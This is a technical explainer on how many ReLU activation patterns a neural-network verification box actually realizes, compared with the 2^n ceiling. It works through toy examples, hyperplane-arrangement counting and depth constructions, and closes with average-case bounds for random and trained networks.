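# How many ReLU activation patterns a verification region realizes, and what that means for branch-and-bound

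## What is an activation pattern, and where does the figure 2^n come from?

An activation pattern is a record of which neurons in a neural network are on and which are off for a given input. Within a single pattern the network is a linear formula, which is easy to reason about, but a proof may have to cover a great many patterns. If each of n neurons can be on or off, there are 2^n conceivable patterns. How many of these actually occur is a separate question from how many a proof has to examine one by one.

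### Networks, boxes and bounds

A ReLU network consists of layers of neurons. Each neuron multiplies the outputs of the previous layer by fixed weights, sums them and adds a constant (the bias). The result is the pre-activation, z. The neuron then outputs max(0, z), which keeps z if it is positive and replaces it with zero if it is negative. This function is called ReLU, for "rectified linear unit". The final layer usually has no ReLU.

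Verification means proving that every input in some set leads to an acceptable output. The set is usually an input box B, which allows each input coordinate an interval of values. The input dimension d is the number of coordinates that may vary. In a typical case, every pixel of a photograph may shift by up to a small amount ε, and the correct label must keep the highest score. Bunel, Lu and colleagues (2020), in *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, put such requirements into one standard form. They add a few layers to the end of the network so that it has a single output, and the requirement holds exactly when the minimum of this output over B is positive.

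The paper's toy example has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each ranging from −2 to 2, and two hidden neurons with pre-activations x₁ + x₂ and −x₁ − x₂. The neurons' values after the ReLU are a and b, and the output is y = −a − b. The task is to prove that y stays above −5.

A verifier begins by bounding every pre-activation over the box. The simplest method is interval arithmetic. Over a box with centre c and half-widths r₁, …, r_d, a weighted sum w·x + β has minimum w·c + β − Σ|wᵢ|rᵢ and maximum w·c + β + Σ|wᵢ|rᵢ, because each coordinate can independently take the end of its interval that minimizes or maximizes the sum. The ReLU then replaces any negative bound by zero, and the resulting intervals form the box for the next layer. In the toy example both pre-activations lie in [−4, 4], so a and b lie in [0, 4], and y lies in [−8, 0].

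The bound of −8 is correct but too weak to prove y > −5. Reaching it would require a = 4 and b = 4 at once, but a is positive only where b is zero, so the true minimum is −4. *Solution-aware vs global ReLU selection* (Liao, Genest and colleagues, 2025) explains that interval bounds in general are exact for the first layer but lose precision from the second onward, because the calculation ignores dependencies among the neurons it takes as inputs. Better methods carry linear functions of the input through the layers instead of intervals, but their bounds, though safe, can still be loose.

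The lower bound l and upper bound u on a neuron's pre-activation determine whether the neuron is stable. It is stable if l ≥ 0, in which case it acts as the identity throughout the box, or if u ≤ 0, in which case it outputs zero throughout. It is unstable if l < 0 < u, and n is the number of unstable neurons. Because the computed bounds can be loose, n can include neurons whose pre-activations never change sign inside the box.

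### One pattern, one linear program

Suppose someone fixes the state of every neuron. An "on" neuron multiplies its pre-activation by 1 and an "off" neuron multiplies it by 0, so the maximum disappears from the formula. For two hidden layers, let D₁ and D₂ be diagonal matrices with a 1 for each neuron that is on and a 0 for each that is off. The output is then

W₃D₂(W₂D₁(W₁x + b₁) + b₂) + b₃,

where the W's hold the weights and the b's the biases. This is an affine function of x: a linear function plus a constant. Every pre-activation is affine in x as well, so the condition that a certain neuron is on, or off, becomes a linear inequality on the input.

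Minimizing an affine function subject to linear inequalities is a linear program, which computers can solve in polynomial time. If the minimum for a given choice of states is positive, the property holds for that choice. If it is zero or negative, the minimizing input is a counterexample. If the inequalities have no solution, no input in the box produces that combination of states, so there is nothing to prove.

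Stable neurons have only one possible state over the box, so only the n unstable neurons can vary. Each of these has two states, which gives 2^n combinations and therefore at most 2^n linear programs.

*Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025) notes that the network becomes affine over the box once every unstable neuron has a fixed state. It concludes that an exact verifier that distinguishes those states faces, in the worst case, a number of subproblems that grows as 2^n, where n is the number of unstable neurons. *Learning to Split* (Swisa and Katz, 2025) gives a cruder version, with the total number of ReLUs in the exponent. Zhou and colleagues mention a network with 800 to 1,600 unstable neurons, and 2^800 has 241 digits.

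They also point out that stabilizing some neurons by computing tighter bounds shrinks the worst case multiplicatively, so ten fewer unstable neurons divide it by 1,024. But if those ten neurons never changed sign in the box, the number of combinations that occur does not change.

The same 2^n turns up if one hands the problem to a general-purpose optimizer. The usual encoding gives each unstable neuron a variable δ that must equal 0 (off) or 1 (on), and writes the ReLU's output v as

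v ≥ 0, v ≥ z, v ≤ uδ, v ≤ z − l(1 − δ).

Setting δ = 0 forces v = 0, and setting δ = 1 forces v = z. With n such variables there are 2^n assignments.

*Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) repairs an earlier proof that exact verification is NP-complete and shows that it stays NP-hard for networks with a single hidden layer and a single output. These results concern the worst case, so they do not determine how much work a particular network and box will require. The proof of membership in NP uses the observation above, guessing a state for each neuron and then solving one linear program. Sälzer and Lange conclude that verification takes only polynomial time if the number of ReLUs has a fixed limit.

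### Which combinations count as patterns

In the toy example n = 2, so there are four combinations. The first neuron is on and the second off wherever x₁ + x₂ > 0, and the reverse holds wherever x₁ + x₂ < 0. The pre-activations can't both be positive or both be negative, because one is minus the other, so the other two combinations can occur only where both are zero. That happens only on the line x₁ + x₂ = 0, which has no area.

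Definitions differ on whether to count that line. *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (Hanin and Rolnick, 2019) requires every pre-activation to be strictly positive or strictly negative, which excludes the line. *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* (Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman, 2025) defines "off" as zero or below, which makes the line a third activation region, though not a "proper", full-dimensional one. Here, a pattern counts as realized only if some open set of inputs in the box produces it. The pattern count, R(B), is the number of realized patterns, so the toy example has R(B) = 2.

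The inputs that share a pattern form its activation region. Hanin and Rolnick prove that such a region is always convex. In the first layer, each neuron's state restricts the input to one side of a flat boundary, and an intersection of such half-spaces is convex. Inside that intersection, the second layer's pre-activations are affine in the input, so its neurons' states also restrict the input to half-spaces. The same argument applies to each later layer. Because the box is convex too, a pattern can't occupy two disconnected pieces of it. The number of patterns in the box therefore equals the number of activation regions in it.

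The boundaries are the neurons' switching surfaces, where a pre-activation is exactly zero. For first-layer neurons, these are hyperplanes (lines, if there are two inputs). Deeper neurons' surfaces can bend, but only where they meet the switching surface of a neuron in an earlier layer.

Much of the literature counts linear regions instead of activation regions. Hanin and Rolnick define linear regions by the function the network computes, regardless of which neurons are active. They are the connected pieces of the input space that remain after removing every point where the gradient of the output jumps. The gradient is constant inside each activation region, so there are at least as many activation regions as linear regions. There can be more, because the output may follow the same formula in two neighbouring activation regions. This happens, for instance, if a whole layer outputs zero, so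 that changes in the earlier layers no longer affect the result. Hanin and Rolnick show that, for typical weights, most activation regions lie in different linear regions and the two counts are close.

Even a small network can have more activation regions than linear pieces. Stargalla and colleagues give an example with two inputs, here called x and y, and six hidden neurons that computes max(−y, min(0, −x)). Of the 64 possible activation patterns, seven occur somewhere in the plane, and five of those occur on regions with positive area. The function has only three linear pieces, but a verifier that works by fixing neurons has to distinguish all five regions, so R(B) counts activation regions. Stargalla and colleagues also found six non-equivalent definitions of "linear region" in use, so a published count may not be comparable with R(B).

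### How a verifier avoids trying everything

No practical verifier starts by listing combinations. It first replaces each unstable ReLU by a convex set that contains the ReLU's graph, a step called relaxation. The standard choice comes from Ehlers (2017), in *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks*. For an unstable neuron with bounds l < 0 < u, its output v must satisfy

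v ≥ 0, v ≥ z, v ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

The first two inequalities keep v on or above the ReLU, and the third keeps it on or below the straight line from (l, 0) to (u, u). Together they enclose a triangle with corners at (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u), which is the smallest convex set that contains the ReLU's graph between l and u. The triangle is tallest at z = 0, where its height is −ul/(u − l), so wide bounds on both sides of zero mean a large potential error. Liao and colleagues prove that letting δ in the 0-or-1 encoding take any value between 0 and 1 gives the same triangle.

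With triangles in place of all the unstable ReLUs, a single linear program gives a lower bound on the output over the entire box. In the toy example, write z for x₁ + x₂. Both neurons have l = −4 and u = 4, so a ≤ (z + 4)/2 and b ≤ (−z + 4)/2. Adding these gives a + b ≤ 4, hence y ≥ −4, and the property y > −5 holds. The verifier has fixed no neuron at all. (Bunel and colleagues print this bound as −3, but the input (2, 2) gives y = −4.)

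Often the relaxation is too loose to settle the matter, and the verifier has to split the problem. The usual procedure is branch and bound, here with the property in standard form, so that the output must be positive:

1. Take an open subproblem from the list. At the start there is just one, the full box with no unstable neuron fixed.
2. Compute a lower bound on the output from the relaxation. If the bound is positive, or if the constraints contradict one another, close the subproblem.
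3. Otherwise look for an actual input whose output is zero or negative. If one turns up, it is a counterexample and the search ends.
4. If neither step settles the subproblem, pick an unstable neuron and create two new subproblems, one with the neuron on and one with it off. The triangle for that neuron disappears in both, since each half of a ReLU is a straight line.
5. Repeat until a counterexample appears or the list is empty. An empty list proves the property.

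The subproblems form a binary tree, and the ones that need no further split are its leaves. The procedure must end, because a subproblem with every neuron fixed is an exact linear program. (Some verifiers split the input box instead of the neurons. Bunel and colleagues found that effective on small problems with few inputs.)

Swisa and Katz give a two-neuron example that does need a split. The inputs are x₁ in [−1, 1] and x₂ in [0, 1], the pre-activations are 2x₁ and x₁ − x₂, and the output y = −max(0, 2x₁) + max(0, x₁ − x₂) must satisfy y > −0.5. In the branch where the first neuron is off, x₁ ≤ 0, so x₁ − x₂ cannot be positive either. The output is therefore zero, and the branch closes without a split on the second neuron. This one leaf covers two of the four combinations, one of which occurs on no open set of inputs. In the other branch, the input (0.3, 0.7) gives y = −0.6, so the property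 is false and the search stops.

A leaf reached after k splits accounts for 2^(n−k) combinations. The tree has 2^n leaves only if every branch reaches n splits. Liao and colleagues therefore say that branch and bound in practice requires far less computation than the exponential worst case, but they also stress that hard instances can still produce too many branches to handle.

### Three different numbers

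Discussions of "exponentially many patterns" tend to conflate three quantities. The first is the ceiling, 2^n, which follows from the computed bounds alone. The second is the pattern count R(B), which depends on the network and the box but not on the verifier. It can't exceed the ceiling, because any neuron that switches inside the box must have bounds on both sides of zero. The third is the number of leaves in the branch-and-bound tree, which depends on the property, the quality of the relaxation and the order of the splits. The order matters in Swisa and Katz's example, where fixing the first neuron off also settles the second, but fixing the second off leaves the first undecided.

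For the toy network of Bunel and colleagues, the ceiling is 4 patterns, 2 are realized, and the tree has one leaf. In other cases, a tree can have as many leaves as there are realized patterns, or more.

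## What decides how many combinations a box realizes?

In a network with one hidden layer, the pattern count depends on which of the neurons' switching surfaces cross one another inside the box. When there are few inputs, only small groups of surfaces can meet at a point, which keeps the count low. In deeper networks, the same rule holds only within each region where the earlier layers' activation pattern is fixed, and some deeper networks realize all 2^n combinations as a single input coordinate varies.

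### Counting regions by counting crossings

Because interval bounds are exact in the first layer, a neuron there is unstable exactly when its hyperplane (a point if d = 1, a line if d = 2, a plane if d = 3) passes through the interior of the box. The hyperplanes of the n unstable neurons cut the box into regions, and R(B) is the number of regions.

For example, suppose x₁ and x₂ each range from −1 to 1, and three neurons have pre-activations x₁, x₂ and x₁ + x₂ − 1.5. The first two pre-activations range from −1 to 1 and the third from −3.5 to 0.5, so all three neurons are unstable and the ceiling is 8 combinations. The lines x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 0 divide the box into quadrants. The third line runs from (1, 0.5) to (0.5, 1) and cuts off the top right corner. It meets the other two lines only outside the box, at (0, 1.5) and (1.5, 0). The box therefore realizes five combinations, one for each region: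 the corner, the rest of the top right quadrant, and the other three quadrants.

We can get this number without a picture by counting the subsets of hyperplanes that have a point in common inside the box, including the empty subset. Here those are the empty subset, the three single lines, and the one pair of lines that crosses inside the box, so the count is 1 + 3 + 1 = 5.

This crossing rule requires the hyperplanes to be in general position, meaning that whenever k of them meet inside the box, their intersection has dimension d − k. In three dimensions, for example, two planes can meet in a line and three in a point, but no four can share a point. Weights and biases drawn at random from a continuous distribution satisfy this condition with probability 1.

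We can see why the rule works by adding the hyperplanes one at a time. The box starts as a single region, which corresponds to the empty subset. A new hyperplane H splits every region it passes through into two, so the number of regions it adds is the number of pieces into which the earlier hyperplanes divide H within the box. The part of H inside the box is a convex set with one dimension fewer, so the same rule applies to it, and its pieces correspond to the subsets of earlier hyperplanes that share a point with H inside the box. Adding H to each of these subsets gives exactly the new subsets that the rule counts.

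Thomas Zaslavsky proved the general theorem in the 1970s. *Whitney Numbers for Poset Cones* (Dorpalen-Barry, Kim and Reiner, 2019) states it for any intersection of half-spaces whose boundaries belong to the arrangement. The theorem applies to a box once its 2d faces are added to the arrangement, and the faces add nothing to the sum because they never enter the interior. *Inside-Out Polytopes* (Beck and Zaslavsky, 2005) derives the same count by counting grid points in a polytope cut by hyperplanes. This version requires rational coordinates, which any network stored in a computer has. It also requires every intersection that touches the polytope to pass through its interior, which fails if hyperplanes cross only on the box's boundary.

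The theorem still holds without general position, but some intersections then have a weight greater than 1. Three lines through a single point make six regions, although eight subsets of the lines have a common point. The plane and each line have weight 1 and the shared point has weight 2, so the total is 1 + 3 + 2 = 6. In the toy network of Bunel and colleagues, both neurons switch between active and inactive on the same line, so there is only one hyperplane to count and the total is 1 + 1 = 2.

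The rule also explains why the pattern count can change while the network and the number of inputs stay the same. Here are the three neurons from above in boxes of different sizes, all centred on the origin:

| Range of each input | Unstable neurons | Ceiling | Crossings inside | Patterns realized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 to 0.5 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 1 + 2 + 1 = 4 |
| −1 to 1 | 3 | 8 | 1 | 1 + 3 + 1 = 5 |
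| −2 to 2 | 3 | 8 | 3 | 1 + 3 + 3 = 7 |

In the smallest box, the third neuron is stable and every remaining combination occurs. In the middle box, the third neuron is unstable but its line crosses no other line, so it doubles the number of possible combinations and adds only one region. In the largest box, all the crossings are inside, and the only missing combination has the first two neurons off and the third on. The share of combinations that occur falls from all to five eighths, then rises to seven eighths. A count over the entire input space can mislead in the same way. *The Varchenko-Gel'fand Ring of a Cone* (2021) has an example with 1 + 3 + 2 = 6 regions, of which a particular cone contains 1 + 2 = 3.

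### What few inputs rule out

General position does not allow more than d hyperplanes to share a point, so only subsets with d members or fewer can contribute to the count. There are C(n, i) subsets of size i, where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i things out of n. Therefore

R(B) ≤ C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, d).

With n = 50 and d = 5, this is 1 + 50 + 1,225 + 19,600 + 230,300 + 2,118,760 = 2,369,936. The ceiling, 2^50, is about 1.1 × 10^15, which is about 475 million times as large.

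This bound also holds for hyperplanes that are not in general position. A very small change to the biases can put them in general position without eliminating any region, because every region contains a small ball on which all the pre-activations are bounded away from zero.

When n is much larger than d, the sum is close to n^d/d!, as Hanin and Rolnick note. For the example, this gives 2.6 million. Doubling the number of neurons multiplies the bound by roughly 2^d but squares the ceiling of 2^n. With 100 neurons and five inputs, the bound rises about 33-fold to 79,375,496, while the ceiling rises from about 10^15 to 10^30. For a single hidden layer and a handful of inputs, 2^n is therefore far too high to be a useful estimate of the number of patterns.

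A box can realize far fewer patterns than the bound allows. If n distinct hyperplanes pass through the box and no two cross inside it, they divide it into n + 1 regions, regardless of the number of inputs. With 50 neurons and five inputs, the number of patterns can be anywhere from 51 to 2,369,936, depending on how the hyperplanes cross inside the box.

Huchette, Muñoz and colleagues (2023) point out in *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* that the bound equals 2^n only if d ≥ n. Boxes around images can easily have that many inputs. Even when d ≥ n, a single hidden layer realizes all 2^n patterns only if one input in the box puts every neuron at zero. When the hyperplanes are in general position, this follows from the crossing rule, because the total reaches 2^n only if every subset of the n hyperplanes is counted, including the full set.

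Even without general position, a box that realizes all the patterns of n neurons must contain an input where all n pre-activations are zero. The list of pre-activations is an affine function of the input, so the lists that the box produces form a convex set. If this set did not contain the all-zero list, some weighted sum of the pre-activations, with weights that are not all zero, would be nonnegative throughout the box. But if all the patterns occur, some input gives each pre-activation the opposite sign to its weight, which makes the weighted sum negative. So the set must contain the all-zero list.

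In the middle box of the table, the first two neurons are both zero only at the origin, where the third is −1.5. The three are therefore never zero at the same point, so some combination must be missing.

Exact counting remains hard in general, even with the crossing rule. If d is small and fixed, a computer can test every subset of up to d hyperplanes. For 50 neurons and five inputs, this takes at most about 2.4 million small linear programs, but the number of subsets grows quickly with d. Stargalla and colleagues prove that counting the regions of a network with one hidden layer is #P-hard, so no algorithm can count them in polynomial time unless a widely believed conjecture is false. For two or more hidden layers, they show that under standard assumptions no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate the count to within an exponential factor.

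### A second layer bends the surfaces

Now give the three-neuron network a second layer with one neuron, whose pre-activation is ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂) − 0.5. Interval arithmetic puts this between −0.5 and 1.5, so there are four unstable neurons and 16 combinations. The new neuron's pre-activation follows a different formula in each quadrant:

| First three neurons | Fourth pre-activation | Fourth neuron |
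|---|---|---|
| off, off, off | −0.5 | always off |
| on, off, off | x₁ − 0.5 | off or on |
| off, on, off | x₂ − 0.5 | off or on |
| on, on, off | x₁ + x₂ − 0.5 | off or on |
| on, on, on | x₁ + x₂ − 0.5, which is above 1 here | always on |

The fourth neuron's switching surface runs up from the bottom edge of the box along x₁ = 0.5 to (0.5, 0), then diagonally to (0, 0.5), and leaves the box along x₂ = 0.5. It cuts three of the five regions in two, so the box realizes 8 of the 16 possible patterns. Six of the eight missing patterns don't occur because the first layer never produces their first three states together. In the other two, "off, off, off, on" and "on, on, on, off", the first-layer states and the fourth neuron's state each occur in the box, but never at the same point.

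The surface bends where it meets the first-layer lines x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 0. Each first-layer region is convex and the surface is flat inside it, so the crossing rule applies there. One can therefore count a deep network's regions layer by layer. For each region produced by the earlier layers, one counts the subsets of the next layer's hyperplanes that share a point inside it, then adds up the results. In the example, the sum is 1 + 2 + 2 + 2 + 1 = 8.

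Jordan, Lewis and Dimakis (2019) prove in *Provable Certificates for Adversarial Examples* that if the weights and biases are in general position, two regions that share a full side differ in the state of exactly one neuron. A path through the box can therefore connect any two realized patterns by changing one neuron at a time. The toy network of Bunel and colleagues is an exception because crossing its one line flips both neurons.

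The bound from the previous subsection fails for deep networks. *Bounding and Counting Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (Serra, Tjandraatmadja and Ramalingam, 2018) contains a counterexample with one input and three neurons, although it is used there to make a different point. The first layer has pre-activations x and 1 − x, and the second layer has pre-activation 4·ReLU(x) + 2·ReLU(1 − x) − 3. For x < 0 this is −1 − 2x, which is zero at x = −0.5. Between 0 and 1 it is 2x − 1, which is zero at x = 0.5. Beyond 1 it is 4x − 3, which is positive. So as x increases, the third neuron is on, then off, then on again, and its switching surface consists of two separate points.

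Over the interval from −1 to 2, the neurons switch at −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. These points divide the interval into five regions, each with a different pattern. Three neurons in a single layer could make at most four regions on an interval, since each would switch at most once.

### Limits for deep networks

If every layer can cut every existing region, the limits for the layers multiply. Serra and colleagues credit the resulting bound to a 2017 paper by Guido Montúfar. For a network with L hidden layers of n₁, …, n_L neurons, let d_l be the smallest of the numbers d, n₁, …, n_l. Then the number of regions is at most the product, over all the layers, of

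C(n_l, 0) + C(n_l, 1) + … + C(n_l, d_l).

For the four-neuron example this gives 7 × 2 = 14, against the 8 patterns that occur in the box.

The quantity d_l appears because a narrow layer loses dimensions that later layers cannot restore. If the first layer has one neuron, every later layer depends on a single number, so all the later switching surfaces are parallel in the input space. Serra and colleagues call this a bottleneck.

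Neurons that are off have a similar effect even in a wider layer. Huchette and colleagues give an example with two inputs and two layers of two neurons each. Where both first-layer neurons are off, the second layer's pre-activations are constant, so only one second-layer pattern can occur. In each of the two regions where just one is on, the first layer's output moves along a line, which the second-layer neurons can cut into at most three parts. All four second-layer patterns can appear only where both first-layer neurons are on. The total is at most 1 + 3 + 3 + 4 = 11, compared with 16 from the product bound.

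Serra and colleagues generalize this observation into a bound that sums the products C(n₁, j₁) × … × C(n_L, j_L) over all whole numbers j₁, …, j_L of zero or more, where each j_l is at most d, at most n_l, and at most n_k − j_k for every earlier layer k. For the network with two layers of two neurons, the bound is 11. The refinement matters for narrow layers. If every layer has at least twice as many neurons as there are inputs, the last condition excludes nothing and the formula reduces to the product bound.

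### Networks with as many patterns as possible

An upper bound would mean little if no network came near it, but several constructions show that depth really can produce enormous numbers of patterns from few inputs. The simplest is the mirror map in Telgarsky (2015), *Representation Benefits of Deep Feedforward Networks*. It sends a number h between 0 and 1 to 2h if h is at most 1/2, and to 2(1 − h) otherwise. The graph is a tent that rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0. Two ReLUs are enough to compute it on this interval:

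2·ReLU(h) − 4·ReLU(h − 1/2).

Applying the map twice gives two tents, and applying it L times gives 2^(L−1) tents, with 2^L straight pieces.

Suppose the input x ranges from 0 to 1 and L layers each apply the map once. In every layer, h stays between 0 and 1, so the neuron with pre-activation h never switches off, and only the neuron with pre-activation h − 1/2 switches. With L = 2, the first layer's neuron switches at x = 1/2 and the second layer's at x = 1/4 and x = 3/4. As x increases, their states are off-off, off-on, on-on and then on-off, so all four combinations occur. Each further layer cuts every interval in half, so the L switching neurons produce all 2^L possible patterns.

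Neither consequence of the crossing rule holds here. There is only one input, and no value of x puts all the switching neurons at zero. Twenty switching neurons in a single layer could produce at most 21 patterns on an interval, but spread across twenty layers, they can produce 1,048,576.

The pieces need not have equal lengths. Huchette and colleagues describe a zigzag with four linear pieces, on the intervals from 0 to 0.25, 0.25 to 0.5, 0.5 to 0.9 and 0.9 to 1. On each piece, the output covers the full range from 0 to 1, so repeating the layer L times gives 4^L linear regions. Serra and colleagues prove that for one input, the product bound (n₁ + 1) × … × (n_L + 1) is the exact maximum if each layer has at least three neurons.

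With more inputs, the idea is to fold space. Montúfar, Pascanu and colleagues (2014), in *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks*, start from the function that sends (x₁, x₂) to (|x₁|, |x₂|). It lays all four quadrants on top of one another, so whatever boundaries the next layer draws in the folded plane appear four times in the original one. In the full construction, each layer divides its neurons into d groups, one for each input coordinate. A group of p neurons folds its coordinate p times, and together the groups map p^d separate cubes onto the same unit cube. The next layer does the same to that cube, and the final layer cuts it with hyperplanes in general position. The result has at least

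(⌊n₁/d⌋ × … × ⌊n_{L−1}/d⌋)^d × [C(n_L, 0) + … + C(n_L, d)]

linear regions, where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. The construction requires every layer to have at least d neurons. Serra and colleagues improve each factor ⌊n_l/d⌋ to ⌊n_l/d⌋ + 1 if every layer has at least 3d neurons.

For 50 neurons and five inputs, these formulas give the following:

| Arrangement | Some network has at least | No network has more than |
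|---|---|---|
| 1 layer of 50 | 2,369,936 | 2,369,936 |
| 2 layers of 25 | 531,925,056 | 4,679,380,836 |
| 5 layers of 10 | 668,991,488 | about 1.1 × 10^14 |

The upper bound for five layers is about a tenth of the ceiling of 2^50, but the last two columns in that row are far apart, so the true maximum may be much lower. Even the guaranteed figure is more than 280 times the maximum for a single layer. These counts cover the entire input space, but a verification box of any size can contain just as many regions, because rescaling and shifting the inputs to the first layer can move the whole arrangement into the box.

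So geometry does not guarantee that a box with few inputs has few patterns. Montúfar and colleagues show that networks with many regions don't require perfectly tuned weights. Every region has positive volume and still exists after a sufficiently small change to the weights, so all networks close enough to the constructed one have at least as many regions. Drawing the weights at random from a suitable range therefore has a nonzero chance of producing that many regions, though the chance may be tiny.

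Larger changes can remove most of the patterns. *Deep Neural Variation Spaces* (2026) considers layers that each compute a times the mirror map, for some a of at most 1/2. Their composition is the original tent multiplied by a(2a)^(L−1), with no further oscillation. The first layer's output never rises above 1/2, where the next layer would fold it, so no neuron switches after the first layer and the number of patterns falls from 2^L to 2. The paper also proves that representing the full sawtooth requires a norm (a measure of the overall size of the weights) that grows exponentially with L, whatever the depth of the network.

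Training is also not guaranteed to find such weights. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that Telgarsky's later results on depth prove that a compact deep network exists for certain functions, but leave open whether training would find it. Hanin and Rolnick's average-case results suggest that ordinary networks stay far below the maximum.

### Neurons that only look unstable

So far, every neuron counted in n has switched somewhere in the box, but from the second layer on, a counted neuron may never switch. Suppose a second-layer neuron has pre-activation ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(−x₁) − 1.5, where x₁ ranges from −1 to 1. Each ReLU lies between 0 and 1, so interval arithmetic gives bounds of −1.5 and 0.5, and a verifier that relies on these bounds will list the neuron as unstable. But the two ReLUs are never both positive, so their sum is |x₁|, which is at most 1. The pre-activation therefore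 never exceeds −0.5, and the neuron is off throughout the box. A falsely unstable neuron like this one doubles the ceiling on the number of patterns without adding any.

The neuron with pre-activation −x₁ also adds no combinations that occur if the network already has one with pre-activation x₁. Unlike the falsely unstable neuron, it does switch inside the box, but on the same line as the x₁ neuron. If the four-neuron example gains both of these extra neurons, it has six apparently unstable neurons and 64 possible combinations, of which 8 still occur. Tighter bounds can show that the falsely unstable neuron is stable, which reduces the 64 to 32. They can't remove the duplicate from the count, because its bounds are already exact.

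In this case the triangle relaxation is tight enough to prove the neuron stable. It gives ReLU(x₁) ≤ (x₁ + 1)/2 and ReLU(−x₁) ≤ (1 − x₁)/2, so the two ReLUs sum to at most 1 and the upper bound on the pre-activation becomes −0.5.

In the mirror-map network, the gap between the ceiling and the number of realized patterns comes entirely from loose bounds. After the first layer, interval arithmetic places h between −2 and 2, although its true range is 0 to 1, so the neuron with pre-activation h looks unstable in every layer except the first. With ten layers, this makes 19 apparently unstable neurons and a ceiling of 524,288 patterns, but the network realizes only 1,024. The triangle relaxation recovers the true range in every layer, because it implies that ReLU(h − 1/2) is at most h/2, so the next layer's h cannot be negative. That leaves ten unstable neurons and lowers the ceiling to 1,024,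 the number of patterns realized.

Triangle relaxations can be loose too. *Empirical Bounds on Linear Regions of Deep Rectifier Networks* (Serra and Ramalingam, 2020) describes how to find a neuron's true range by maximizing and minimizing its pre-activation over the exact 0-or-1 encoding of the layers before it. This determines whether the neuron is stable, but each neuron needs its own optimization problems, which are NP-hard in general.

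A neuron that truly switches in the box can still be stable in parts of it, as the fourth neuron in the example is when both x₁ and x₂ are negative. Serra and Ramalingam derive simple conditions for this from the signs of the weights. A neuron whose bias is zero or negative can be on only if at least one neuron that feeds into it with a positive weight is on. A neuron with a positive bias can be off only if at least one neuron that feeds into it with a negative weight is on. They use these conditions to work out how many neurons in a layer can still switch when k neurons in the previous layer are on, then use that number in the bound instead of the layer's full width.

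The refined bound was tested on small networks trained to recognize handwritten digits, each with ten output units and 22 neurons split between two hidden layers. The improvement depended heavily on that split. When the second hidden layer had a single neuron, the refinement closed 98.3% of the gap between the earlier bound and the exact number of regions. When both hidden layers had at least six neurons, it closed 2% or less.

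## How many patterns do random and trained networks have?

A random network with few inputs usually has about as many patterns as a single layer with the same number of neurons, regardless of depth. Training tends to change that number by a small factor and can move regions from one part of the input space to another. Almost all the evidence comes from networks with one to three inputs, or from lines and planes through larger input spaces. For networks with more inputs than neurons, the main theorem gives no upper bound below 2^N, where N is the total number of neurons.

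### An upper bound on the average

The theorem is Theorem 5 in Hanin and Rolnick. It concerns a network with d inputs, one output and N ReLUs, whose weights and biases are random and may depend on one another. It makes these assumptions:

- No two connections share a weight, which excludes convolutional networks. The weights have a joint probability density.
- Any group of biases has a probability density, even given all the weights and the other biases.
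- Gradients are moderate on average. Write ∇z(x) for the gradient of a neuron's pre-activation with respect to the input. For some constant C_grad, the average of ‖∇z(x)‖^m is at most C_grad^m, for every neuron, every input x and every whole number m ≥ 1.
- Biases do not bunch together. For some constant C_bias, the joint density of any k biases, given all the other parameters, never exceeds C_bias^k.

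There are then numbers T and δ₀, which depend on C_grad and C_bias, such that in every cube with sides longer than δ₀ the average number of activation regions per unit of volume is at most

(TN)^d / d! if N ≥ d, and 2^N if N ≤ d.

The average is over the random weights and biases. Apart from T, the first formula is the same as the n^d/d! for a single layer. Depth does not appear in it directly, but can affect it through C_grad. If all layers are equally wide and the weights have the usual starting variance (2 divided by the number of incoming connections), C_grad depends on the ratio of depth to width, which is small in wide networks.

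The proof counts corners. Wherever a region overlaps the cube, the overlap is a convex polytope, so it has at least one corner. That corner lies on some k-dimensional face of the cube, at a point where exactly k neurons are at zero, and at most 2^k regions meet there. The assumptions on gradients and biases limit how often k neurons reach zero together: on average, at most t^k·C(N, k) times per unit of k-dimensional volume, for some constant t. A cube with side δ has C(d, k)·2^(d−k) faces of dimension k, each with volume δ^k. Multiplying these and adding up over k shows that the average number of regions in the cube is at most

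2^d × [sum over k from 0 to d of C(d, k)·C(N, k)·(tδ)^k].

If δ > 1/t, replacing every (tδ)^k with (tδ)^d can only increase the sum, and rounding up further gives the theorem with T = 16t.

That last step requires the minimum side length, which is a serious limitation for verification, where boxes are often tiny. The sum holds for a cube of any size, but as δ shrinks it approaches 2^d, the number of corners of the cube, even though a small enough cube almost always contains just one region. For an image with 784 pixels, that limit is 2^784, which is too large to be useful. The bound's constant is also large. At δ = 1/t, the smallest size the proof covers, the bound is (16N)^d/d!. With five inputs, that is about a million times as many regions as a single layer of N neurons can make in the entire input space.

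The theorem bounds an average, so individual networks can exceed the bound. At most one network in 100 can have more than 100 times the average, but the theorem doesn't identify which ones. Hanin and Rolnick suspect that depth affects the spread more than the mean. A single layer in general position always has the same number of regions over the whole input space, while in deeper networks the number varies from one random draw to another.

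Training turns random starting weights into different random weights, so the theorem can also cover trained networks, provided that C_grad and C_bias remain bounded. Hanin and Rolnick see no reason in principle why both must stay bounded. They expect C_grad to do so in very wide networks but have not checked all the details. Networks that start with every bias at zero violate the assumption on biases, but setting the biases to zero never increases the total number of regions.

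### Why neurons rarely switch many times

The reason for the low average is easiest to see with one input. Write a neuron's pre-activation as z(x) − b, where b is random. The neuron switches wherever the graph of z crosses the height b. A steep stretch of the graph passes through more heights than a flat one, so it is more likely to include b. If b has density ρ, the average number of crossings over an interval is the integral of |z′(x)|·ρ(z(x)), which is at most C_grad·C_bias times the interval's length. Adding up over all the neurons gives

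average number of regions ≤ 1 + N × C_grad × C_bias × length.

For a neuron to switch many times, z has to cross b repeatedly. Either z makes large swings, which takes large gradients, or it makes small ones and b has to lie in the narrow range they cover. Hanin and Rolnick argue that both cases are unlikely under a sensible random initialization and difficult to reach by gradient-based training.

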